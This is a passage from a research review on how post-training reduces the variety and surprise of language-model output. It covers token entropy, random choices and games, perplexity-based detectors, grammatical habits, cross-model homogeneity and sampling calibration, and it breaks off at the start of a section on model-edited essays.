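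The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in about 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety on this task and won about half of its comparisons. But the judge, as a language model, may favor the kinds of stories that the models it judged tend to write, and the base model is a weak baseline because it was never trained to follow requests. The test also compares stories in pairs. Post-training helps a reader who wants one good story, but it may not help one who asks for 16 different ones.

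### Wrong answers and right answers

Training can reduce variety without harming the user if it only removes wrong answers. Suppose that before training, a model answers a mathematics problem 16 times. Eight answers are right, divided between two methods, and the other eight each contain a different mistake. If all 16 answers are right after training and both methods still appear, diversity has fallen only because the mistakes are gone. If all 16 use the same method, the range of correct solutions has also narrowed.

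To separate these effects, Karouzos and colleagues calculated semantic diversity for all answers and for correct answers alone, on six tasks where a program can check the result. On IFEval, which tests whether a response obeys checkable instructions about its form, 83.4% of the fall in diversity remained among correct answers, so most of it was true narrowing. They put the share at 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for the short programs in MBPP and less than 10% for those in HumanEval, another programming test.

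The MBPP figure is doubtful. According to the averages in the paper's appendix, diversity on the Think route fell from 0.291 to 0.089 among all answers and from 0.196 to 0.064 among correct ones. Dividing the second fall by the first gives about 65%. But only about a fifth of the base model's attempts at these programs were correct, and the score for correct answers requires at least two correct attempts at a problem, so for the base model it leaves out many of the harder problems.

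Variety among correct answers is useful when someone samples a model repeatedly and takes the most common answer. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning both answered correctly about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as diverse, and voting among 16 attempts raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

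### Fewer plausible continuations

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, examine the choice of each token rather than comparing finished answers, as embedding similarity does. They use the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens. It is in effect the perplexity of a model's output under its own probabilities.

In tests with Llama models, the base versions generally had a branching factor two to five times that of the post-trained ones. The gap was widest at the start of a response, where post-training could reduce the branching factor from 12 to 1.2, or from about 3.6 bits of entropy to 0.26. Changing the temperature or the nucleus threshold has little effect on a model with so few alternatives. On a set of science questions, moving from cautious to looser sampling reduced accuracy by 19% for the base Llama 3 70B and by 3% for its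 post-trained version.

The branching factor also tended to fall as a response got longer, including in base models. When Yang and colleagues replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. Some of the narrowing within a response therefore comes from the model conditioning on its own text. Cao and colleagues had found that base models' text becomes more surprising relative to human text as it grows, but they sampled from the full distribution, while Yang and colleagues removed the least likely 10% or so at each step.

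Post-training may mostly steer a model towards predictable continuations that the base model can already produce. Yang and colleagues had the base Llama 3 70B write text, with a small post-trained Llama supplying a word whenever the larger model was unsure of the next token. Most of these words came near the beginning, and the large model's branching factor dropped afterwards. A few conventional opening words such as "Sure" seem to be enough to make a base model's continuation more predictable.

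The training stage that narrows a model's output most varies between models. On a story-writing task, supervised fine-tuning cut the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 by 42.3%, and preference training cut it by 20.5%. For the 13-billion-parameter version, fine-tuning cut it by 14.9% and preference training by 25.6%. In a separate set of models, fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and two kinds of preference training each lowered it further to 2.17. A repeated form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which collects new judgements as the model changes, avoided part of this further drop.

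### Random numbers, games and poems

Some tasks call for unpredictable answers. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions. Three came from successive stages of Tülu 3, an open training recipe, and the fourth was Meta's own. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained versions strongly favoured 7. The base model also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin.

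West and Potts then had the models play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that had access to the probability of each move and countered the most likely one. A player who chose at random would break even at rock-paper-scissors and escape about 86% of the time in hide-and-seek with seven hiding places. The table shows the results for the models with 70 billion parameters.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Rock-paper-scissors, wins minus losses | Hide-and-seek, rounds won |
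|---|---|---|
| Base | −15.0 points | 75.5% |
| Tülu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | −21.3 | 53.1% |
| Tülu 3, after preference training | −34.0 | 34.9% |
| Tülu 3, complete | −33.6 | 33.2% |
| Meta's post-trained version | −50.1 | 31.0% |

Here both early stages made the model easier to exploit, and the final reinforcement learning changed little.

In the last experiment, people compared four-line poems by the base model and two of the post-trained versions. For each of four topics, they judged 15 poems in separate contests for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics but never the most pleasant one, and it won one of the four contests for preference. Preference had a correlation of −0.08 with originality and 0.34 with pleasantness. Originality therefore had little bearing on which poems the judges preferred, and a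 reward based on such judgements would do little to preserve it. Sixty poems are too few to establish how base and post-trained models compare at writing poetry in general.

### Where the favourite answers come from

A base model's preference for 7 suggests that post-training exaggerates existing tendencies. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tested this with requests such as "Name a tree", which have many equally good answers. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1, the average entropy of the answers fell from 3.19 bits to 1.35 after supervised fine-tuning, then to 1.15 and 1.09 in the later stages. Part of the first drop reflects the model learning to answer, since the base model was continuing raw text.

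Parikh therefore also checked how each model ranked about six popular answers in every category. The base models already ranked the answer most common among today's assistants first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. Fine-tuning OLMo 3.1 did not raise this share, but it gave the favourite answer more of the probability. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) describes a similar process in tasks that call for random choices. A base model's distribution changes with the wording of the prompt, and fine-tuning settles on one of the distributions the base model could already produce.

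Not every favourite has this origin. When Parikh asked OLMo 3.1 to pick a word 200 times, the base model never answered "serendipity". After fine-tuning it was the top answer, at 14%, and the later stages reduced it to 2%. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) examined 15 pairs of base and post-trained models and found that post-training made the choice of whole numbers less even in every pair. The favoured numbers differed between models, and the base model's choices did not predict them.

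### Default answers and answers on request

Most of these experiments measure what a model does when nobody asks for anything unusual. A model that gives the same answer to a neutral question every time might still give a different one when told to. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) calls the narrowing of a model's default answers "default collapse" and the reduced ability to vary them on instruction "steerability loss".

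In one study, researchers used questions about everyday decisions in which two reasonable actions reflect opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six pairs of values, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, using GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, even on topics that the training had left out. At first they could still take the other side on request, but they lost this ability as training continued. Preference training had the same two effects, which were stronger when the penalty for moving away from the original model was weaker.

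The models were mostly not refusing the instruction. When Dierking and colleagues described one of the two values and asked which answer expressed it, the models' accuracy fell along with their ability to follow the instruction. The researchers then briefly trained the final Llama models on questions of this kind. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to more than 90%, while the default stayed largely the same. Some of this recovery may have occurred because the new questions resembled the instructions used to test steerability. Even so, such a quick recovery suggests that the models still had much of what they needed to represent the other side.

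The training was deliberately one-sided and used multiple-choice questions, whereas developers of public assistants train for many goals at once. The loss was also slower when the models answered in their own words, and some versions that no longer picked the opposing answer from a list could still argue for it.

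## Measurements of finished text: is machine prose more predictable than human prose?

Readers usually see only a finished text, not the probabilities behind it. Much of the evidence that machine text is more predictable than human text comes from programs built to tell the two apart.

### Word ranks and perplexity

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) presents a tool that colours each word of a text by its rank among a model's predictions. Words in the top 10 are green, those in the rest of the top 100 yellow, those in the rest of the top 1,000 red, and all others purple. The paper compares 50 texts from each of three human sources (children's books, the New York Times and scientific abstracts) with 50 from each of three machine sources (two versions of GPT-2's output and an automated system that covered local sports and governors' elections for the Washington Post). The human texts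 used words outside GPT-2's top 100 about 2.4 times as often as the machine texts did.

In a test with 35 students, accuracy at spotting generated texts rose from 54% without the colours to 72% with them. The students had a short tutorial between the two rounds, which may explain some of the gain.

The sampling settings explain at least part of the difference in word ranks. One set of GPT-2 texts was generated at a temperature of 0.7, and the other using only the 40 most probable tokens at each step. Gehrmann and colleagues acknowledge that their tool depends on such settings. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2's text at a temperature of 1, with no cutoff, was more surprising than human writing, so the same tool might have failed to detect it.

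Many later detectors use perplexity. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a comparison of detectors, reports that GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo models give machine text systematically lower perplexity than human text. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) shuffles a text and measures the change in perplexity, which is generally larger for machine text. It wrongly flagged about one human text in a thousand, a fifth of the rate for Binoculars, an earlier detector that uses a ratio of perplexities.

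Results vary with the texts. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* reports that machine text was more predictable to GPT-2 on average, yet the detector Binoculars classified only 50.3% of texts correctly. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one, was 0.217. Guessing would give 0.5, so Binoculars usually ranked the human text as more machine-like.

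Some recent models still write more predictable prose than humans, but the size of the difference varies greatly by model. In *Voice Under Revision*, narratives rewritten by GPT-5.4 were much more predictable than the originals, while those rewritten by Gemini 3.1 Pro were only slightly more predictable.

Post-training makes machine prose more predictable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) scored stories by OLMo 2 using a different model from the one that wrote them. Stories from the later versions had about 7% to 10% less surprisal per token. The comparison needed a correction for the opening words, which are hard to predict because no earlier text indicates what the story is about. Before the correction, a story consisting of the single word "Silence" scored 8.9 bits per token. The result doesn't show that the later stories were more predictable than human ones, since a base model's raw samples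 can be more surprising than human text to begin with.

### Fewer extreme sentences

Average predictability can hide a loss of unusual sentences. In *Domain Regeneration*, Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) gave models the openings of Wikipedia and news articles, or just the titles of questions from the forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and had them write the rest. They compared the models' versions with the human originals on readability and four measures of sentence structure.

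Scores for the Llama texts varied less than those for the human texts in 14 of the 15 combinations of measure and source. On readability and two of the structural measures, the human texts also had a long tail of unusually complex cases, which was smaller in the Llama texts for all three sources. One of these measures, the Yngve score, is high for sentences that put a lot of structure before the main verb, such as "That the letter had burned surprised nobody." The temperature was 1, so a low sampling temperature does not explain the narrowing.

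By the readability measure, Llama's Wikipedia articles were harder to read than the originals, and its forum answers were easier. Ju and colleagues conclude that the models tend to exaggerate the differences between genres while varying less within each one. The models therefore did not produce the single average style that Chiang's description of averaged choices might suggest.

Some of the narrowing could come from how the texts were compared. Readability is averaged over a whole article, so scores vary less when articles are longer. Llama's Wikipedia articles were almost twice as long as the originals, but its forum answers were less than a third as long as the human text, and their scores still varied less. The human texts also came from many writers, while each machine collection came from one model. If one person had continued every article, the scores would probably have varied less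 too.

### Grammar and favourite words

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, compared the style of machine and human text in more detail. They split human texts into pairs of 500-word passages, gave the first passage to six models, and asked for 500 more words in the same style. After they removed refusals and unusable answers, their main collection contained 8,290 texts with continuations from every model. They then counted 66 features of grammar and vocabulary.

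GPT-4o used present participial clauses, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring", 5.3 times as often as the human writers. It used nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", 2.1 times as often. The base versions of Llama 3 were much closer to human writing than the post-trained ones, but larger models were not consistently closer than smaller ones. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also found that models used both features more often than humans did in nearly every combination of model and genre it tested, except for Qwen models writing stories.

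GPT-4o also used *that*-clauses as subjects 2.6 times as often as people did, and the other post-trained models used them more often than people to varying degrees. Ju and colleagues had suggested that clauses used as subjects were among the rare structures disappearing from the tail. The findings may differ because the two studies used different models and texts, but both could also be right, since a construction can become more common overall while its most complicated examples disappear.

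The same models overused certain words. GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as the human writers did, and the word appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's passages. Such a word is unusual in human writing, but a reader who knows the model can easily anticipate it. The surprisal of "tapestry" is about 7.3 bits lower when calculated from GPT-4o's word frequencies than from human ones.

Measures of vocabulary may disagree partly because a model can use many different words within each text and still reuse the same words and phrases across texts. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that people used a wider variety of words and phrases than models did. In its larger collections, the phrase "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in machine text and 870 times in human text. By contrast, *Human vs. LLM Creativity* compared individual texts, and in a group of moderately original ones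 the models scored 191 for lexical diversity against 97 for people.

### More rare word pairs in recent models

Clark and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that newer models do not simply write predictable prose. They tested nine frontier and near-frontier models (four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5) and, in only some settings, five small Llama and Olmo models.

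| Setting | Text from each frontier model | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 10 conversations with a simulated user | Film and television subtitles |
| Coding | 5 sessions fixing bugs in public projects | Posts on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site |
| Essays | 70 essays on seven school assignments | 2,934 highly rated student essays |

Clark and colleagues counted pairs of adjacent words that never occurred in a reference collection of human text. They also measured perplexity with a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. For chat and coding, the human texts in the table were the reference, so there was no human score to compare with the models' scores. The finding that all nine models use more rare sequences than people therefore comes from the essays, which the researchers scored against Wikipedia.

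The essay writers were American students in grades 6 to 12, and nobody had asked the models to write like students, so some of the difference may be between adult and teenage prose. But Clark and colleagues did not correct the students' spelling. Misspellings create word pairs that are missing from Wikipedia, and the models' text still had more such pairs.

All nine models also used more inanimate subjects with verbs that normally take living ones, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." In chat, most of them put related words further apart, left "that" out of more relative clauses, and used more stacks of nouns, such as Claude Sonnet 5's "a horror movie soundtrack generator". However, the human baseline for chat was weak because it consisted of subtitles, which are mostly short lines of dialogue. Almost any explanation of mortgages or sunsets would look dense beside them.

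### Translation as a control

A text may contain rare word pairs because its subject is unusual. To control for this, Clark and colleagues translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which should change the wording but keep the meaning. For example, "reader-patience budget" might return as "the limits of the reader's patience". If the translated version has fewer rare pairs, the model could have said roughly the same thing in a more ordinary way.

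The frontier models' text almost always had fewer unattested pairs and lower trigram perplexity after the round trip. The effect was smaller in the essays, where the grammatical differences were also less consistent. Clark and colleagues suggest that long exchanges may encourage more compressed language than single requests.

Translation itself tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, which weakens this control. Translating a novelist's sentences would probably make them more ordinary too, so a fall after translation does not show that the original was unlike human writing. The differences between models are more informative. The same translator had little or no effect on these measures for the Llama models and the base version of Olmo 3, but it changed Olmo 3 Think's text as much as the frontier models' text.

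Within the Olmo family, the effect was larger in the Instruct model than in the base model, and larger still in the Think model, which reasons before it answers. The base model could only write essays, so the three-way comparison is limited to essays. A software fault also gave the Think model a different system prompt, which may have affected its style.

Newer models are not always harder to read. Clark and colleagues made 21 comparisons between Claude Opus 5.5 and Opus 5, using the measures linked to difficulty in each of the three settings. Opus 5.5 scored lower in 19 of them, and in eight the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The comparison does not show what Anthropic changed.

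### A penalty for length

Clark and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and programming encourages dense prose. A program checks whether the answer is right, not whether a person can follow it, and limited space favors brevity. To test whether pressure for brevity can change grammar, they trained a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. They rewarded it for a correct sentence and subtracted a penalty, λ, for every token.

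Each event had at least two correct wordings, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote". With a KL penalty of weight β, the best compromise multiplies the odds of the shorter wording by exp(λ/β) for each token saved. Clark and colleagues used a β of 0.04. If the two wordings were equally likely at first, a λ of 0.01 would raise the shorter one's share to 56%, and a λ of 0.1 would raise it to 92%.

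In the experiment, the model used shorter wordings more often as λ increased. Without a KL penalty, even the smallest λ made it omit "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions it had trained on. People include or omit "that" depending on context, partly to spread information evenly. With neither penalty, training runs ranged from never using the short wording to always using it, much like the random drift that Wang and colleagues described.

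The habit partly spread to constructions that were not in the training data. The model became more likely to drop "that" after "sure" and "so". Of four less closely related choices, only one changed. The model came to favour "the old house's roof" over "the roof of the old house", but only when it was trained without a KL penalty.

The experiment shows that a length penalty can make a model's grammar less like human grammar without making its answers wrong. Clark and colleagues could not observe how the frontier models were trained, so they could not show that a length penalty had this effect on those models. The evidence is also more direct for omitted words than for strange phrases such as "reader-patience budget".

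### Predictable text with unusual phrases

The two bodies of evidence partly measure different things. A trigram model predicts each word from only the two before it, while GPT-2 can use several paragraphs. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" while fixing code, and repeated the unusual phrase "verified red" four times in one conversation. The phrase remains rare in the reference collection however often the model repeats it, but a predictor that uses the earlier conversation as context should assign it a higher probability each time.

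Černý, Kvapilíková and Cinková point out in *Glitter* (2026) that some texts are highly predictable to language models yet incomprehensible to human readers. They study administrative documents, whose standard phrases may appear thousands of times in a model's training data but be unfamiliar to the public.

A model's answers can become more alike in meaning while their wording moves further from ordinary English. Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think version of Olmo 3 lost most of its base model's semantic diversity. Clark and colleagues tested the same two models and found more signs of rare wording in the Think version.

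In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether rare wording makes an expression creative. They had 26 professional writers judge expressions from New Yorker fiction and from passages that models wrote from summaries of it. To count as creative, an expression had to make sense on its own, fit its context and seem original. Rarer expressions were more likely to be judged creative, but the writers still judged the rarest quarter not creative about 91% of the time.

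Rarer expressions fitted their context less well in the passages by two OLMo models, but rarity had no detectable effect on fit in the human passages. One model described each spoken word as "a thread in the slow weaving of trust", which a judge criticised as a mixed metaphor. In a smaller test with five passages each from GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, the odds that an expression was creative were about half those for the human passages. The New Yorker fiction used for comparison is a demanding standard, and ten model passages are too few for a precise estimate.

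Common wording could also be creative. About a quarter of the expressions that at least one writer judged creative had below-average perplexity. One came from a human story about a failing relationship: "Even when you're here, you're not here." The judge valued what it conveyed about the narrator's emotional distance, which a count of rare word pairs would not detect.

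## Repeated sampling: how alike are the answers of one model and of many?

A phrase or plot that looks original in one text may recur when the same model answers the same question again. To find such repetition, researchers ask a model the same open-ended question many times, ask other models and ideally a group of people too, and compare the answers. Each request starts a new conversation, so the model's earlier answers aren't part of its input.

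### One question, many answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They chose 100 of these and drew 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail, using a temperature of 1 and a nucleus threshold of 90%. They then compared the answers by embedding similarity. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair.

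Some answers overlapped word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in describing a range of phone cases. Two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a page about success and wealth, though this is less surprising because they share a developer.

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, which a similarity score doesn't measure. A story with the same plot and new character names doesn't count as different. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers and used 1,000 of them to train a classifier. On the remaining 100, the classifier agreed with their labels 79% of the time according to the main text and 71% according to the appendix, so counts based on it are approximate.

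In the test, each of 20 models answered 1,100 prompts ten times. The usefulness score in the table combines variety with quality. Repeated answers add nothing to the score, and later answers count for less.

| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Usefulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.66 | 4.63 |
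| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Smaller models tended to give more varied answers. The smallest Llama model gave the largest number of different answers, but it was less useful than GPT-4o because many of its answers were poor.

Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts. They named eight different cars as the best to buy in 2023, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers printed in the paper. As names for a dappled-grey filly living in the mountains, GPT-4o suggested Silver Mist, Silvermist (twice), Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. The researchers' suggestions included Oolong, Teazle and Greg.

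Because millions of people consult the same few models, it is fairer to compare a model's repeated answers with the answers of a group than with those of one person. One person asked about cars ten times would probably give the same answer each time too. But when the researchers left earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, three leading models of the time roughly matched the variety of the eight people.

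### Character names and plot turns

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages, using eight ways of prompting (*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, 2026). With an ordinary prompt, two characters drawn at random from the same batch of stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average. Picking every name at random from a list of 14 would give about the same rate. Elara and Elias were among the names that kept recurring.

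Banning the usual names made other names common in their place, and the share of names used by real people fell by more than half. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one such habit, telling stories about Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model.

Plots repeat too, and a count of shared words can miss this. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the opening of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled this. In 50, the policeman tells the man to take the second left, in 18 he tells him to take the second right, and 16 mention a bakery as a landmark. Kafka is a demanding comparison, and his one ending doesn't show how varied the endings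 of 100 ordinary people would be.

For a larger test, they cut 100 stories at many points and had a model write new continuations from each cut. GPT-4 then checked which of the original plot turns came up again. Each plot turn's score is in effect its average surprisal across the cuts, with early cuts counting most. Turns from machine-written stories recurred often, while those from human stories rarely did.

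The method itself produces part of this difference, as with self-perplexity, because a model's own story comes from the same distribution as the continuations. But the method can't explain all of it, since GPT-4 and Llama 3 also repeated each other's plot turns. The scores correlated moderately with people's ratings of how surprising each passage was.

### How alike would any answers be?

Two answers to one question share a topic, a language and usually a format, so they will be fairly similar even if their ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues compared such answers with answers to unrelated questions, which makes no allowance for this. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues obtained the answers of 43 of the original models and looked for pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time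 as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 when a language model sorted the answers by idea, and 0.72 when a clustering program did.

Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of pairs from the same model scored above that, even with settings meant to increase variety. So models do repeat ideas, but less than the gap between 0.8 and 0.1 suggests.

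Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time and reported two main clusters, one about a river and one about a weaver. The current version of their paper calls these "visually prominent regions" of a two-dimensional plot. Schaeffer and colleagues used Claude Fable 5 to check the answers of the 43 models, and it found a river in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%. In a new set of answers from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 80.5% and 13.6%. These results make the answers look more concentrated on one idea than the two clusters suggested, although time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

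People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so models might be following human habit. Nobody can tell without human answers to the same prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues crowdsourced a few but left them out because they suspected language models had written most of them.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) used 390 other prompts, in 13 languages, from an existing collection with about three answers per prompt written by volunteers. Each of 23 open-weight models answered every prompt 50 times. The average similarity was 0.857 for two answers from the same model, 0.750 for answers from two different models and 0.657 for answers from two people. Answers from different models therefore varied more than repeated answers from one model, but less than answers from different people. The figure for people also supports Schaeffer and colleagues' objection,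 since most of the similarity between models would be there if people had answered.

In 12 of the 13 languages, answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people. The exception was Basque, one of the three languages into which the models translated worst. The better a model translated into a language, the more alike its answers in that language were, relative to human answers. The smallest Gemma models scored as diverse in Japanese and Basque partly because their output was incoherent. But the association between translation quality and similarity remained when Davey and colleagues left out cases in which a model often failed to answer in the right language.

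The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could affect the scores. Cutting every answer to 500 characters hardly changed the gap between one model and several people on a measure of shared letter sequences. But Davey and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between different models on the shortened answers, so length may explain some of the difference between 0.750 and 0.657.

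### What embedding similarity leaves out

Even with a fair baseline, embedding similarity may not measure what readers notice. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), Qiu, Hu and colleagues had people rate 90 pairs of answers for overall similarity, and then separately for similarity in meaning and in form. Meaning influenced the overall ratings more than form did, but form also mattered among pairs with equally similar meanings. The researchers had edited some pairs to make their form differ more, so form may matter less in ordinary answers.

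Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with the ratings of meaning and at 0.14 with those of form, and the second correlation is too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation with meaning to 0.61. One pair of answers had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but the raters gave it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 for form.

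Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 279 prompts, with at least 30 answers per model to each, using 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. They turned each measure into a distance, D, and calculated

(D for random pairs − D between models) / (D for random pairs − D within a model),

where the random pairs come from all prompts and models. A score of 1 means that answers from two models are no further apart than two answers from one model. A score of 0 means that they are as far apart as a random pair.

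| Measure | Distance within a model | Distance between models | Distance of random pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence-by-sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Type of closing remark | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

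Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words. The scores support this, but they depend heavily on the random pairs used as a reference. Most of those pairs are answers to different questions, so their embeddings are far apart, which pushes the embedding score towards 1. Without the random pairs, the embedding distance between models is 74% greater than the distance within one, while the difference for shared word sequences is only 12%. Headers and closing remarks set models apart with or without the random pairs. A regular user might recognise a model by how it lays out and ends an answer, even when its advice is much the same as another model's.

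### Are models growing more alike?

The answer to this question also depends on the choice of measure. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They used 100 of Jiang and colleagues' requests and a psychological test that asks for unusual uses of ten everyday objects. Each model answered once, and the researchers compared models that different companies released at around the same time. The average embedding distance (one minus the similarity) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 for the unusual uses, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 for the ordinary requests. Both trends were downward in all 1,000 reruns, which used different models to represent each company.

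Shared ideas may not explain all of the larger fall. Patel and colleagues gave each list of uses a single embedding, so lists could score as more alike just because their layout or length had become more uniform. Early models may also have given bad answers that were bad in different ways, much as the small Gemma models did in Japanese.

Qiu and colleagues followed five families of open-weight models, using one release per family from each of 2024, 2025 and 2026. The embedding distance between models fell by 10%, in agreement with Patel and colleagues. But the distance measured by sentence-by-sentence matching rose by 9.6%, and the models moved apart on 14 of the 21 between-model measures that changed significantly. Within each model, by contrast, answers to the same prompt grew more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed.

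Counting measures gives the type of closing remark as much weight as the ideas in an answer. The distance between models increased most, by 169%, for the type of closing remark, but that measure had little to do with how similar people found the form of two answers. The use of lists was most closely related to those judgements, and on that measure the models became 40% closer. The rise in sentence-by-sentence distance is better evidence that models are becoming less alike, because that measure agreed best with people's judgements of meaning. But the models' answers also came to differ more in length, which may explain some of the rise, since a longer answer has more sentences that may have no match in a shorter one.

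In both papers, then, answers from different models have become more alike in overall subject matter. It is unsettled whether their specific points have too. Qiu and colleagues' trend also comes from open-weight models of modest size, which may not represent the leading systems.

### Why sampling more does not help much

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. The paper attributes such repetition to poor calibration, meaning that a model's probabilities do not match which continuations are valid. A model can put nearly all the probability on a few of the valid options. It can also rank invalid tokens above valid ones, so that no probability cutoff separates them.

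Both faults appear in this invented set of probabilities for the sentence "She put the letter in the".

| Next word | Valid? | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "envelope" | Yes | 90% | 59% |
| "drawer" | Yes | 5% | 14% |
| "of" | No | 2% | 9% |
| "fire" | Yes | 1.5% | 8% |
| "the" | No | 1% | 6% |
| "piano" | Yes | 0.5% | 4% |

A program that keeps only the top two words makes no mistakes, but it can never write "fire" or "piano". To keep "piano", it must also keep "of" and "the". Raising the temperature to 2 spreads the probability more evenly over the valid words, but it also raises the share of errors from 3% to 15%. Over 20 such steps, the chance of an error-free text drops from 54% to 4%.

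The losses from a cutoff multiply in the same way. If a cutoff removes half of the valid continuations at each of 20 steps, only about one valid text in a million remains possible. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove more generally that when many steps mix valid and invalid tokens, any cutoff strict enough to keep the text valid also rules out most valid texts, and the share that remains shrinks exponentially with the number of such steps.

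To test whether real models rank valid next tokens above invalid ones, researchers took unfinished answers and tried candidate tokens from far down the ranking. The model completed each version by greedy decoding, and another model judged whether the result made sense. Valid and invalid tokens were mixed together through much of the ranking, and larger models separated them only slightly better. A cleverer cutoff therefore can't recover most of the missing variety from these models' probabilities.

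The paper sets a standard for diversity that human writing would not meet. It treats all valid answers as equally desirable, so a model gets full marks only if it names every city in the world equally often. People presumably name Paris more often than Valparaíso, so a model that matched human probabilities exactly, which is what pretraining rewards, would still count as poorly calibrated in this sense.

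## Experiments with people's writing: model editing and model assistance

People often give a model a draft to edit, or take ideas and sentences from it as they write. Editing gives more direct evidence about lost content, because researchers can compare the edited text with the original. When people use a model from the start, researchers instead compare them with people who wrote without one.

### Two revisions of the same essay

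In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote opinion pieces for or against self-driving cars and revised them after receiving comments from an expert. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and compared each model's revision with the student's own.

The models worked with and without the expert's comments, under five instructions: revise the essay, rewrite it at a similar length, revise it for grammar, finish it from the first paragraph, and expand on its ideas. Abdulhai and colleagues call the second instruction a minimal edit, although the prompt asks for a rewrite.

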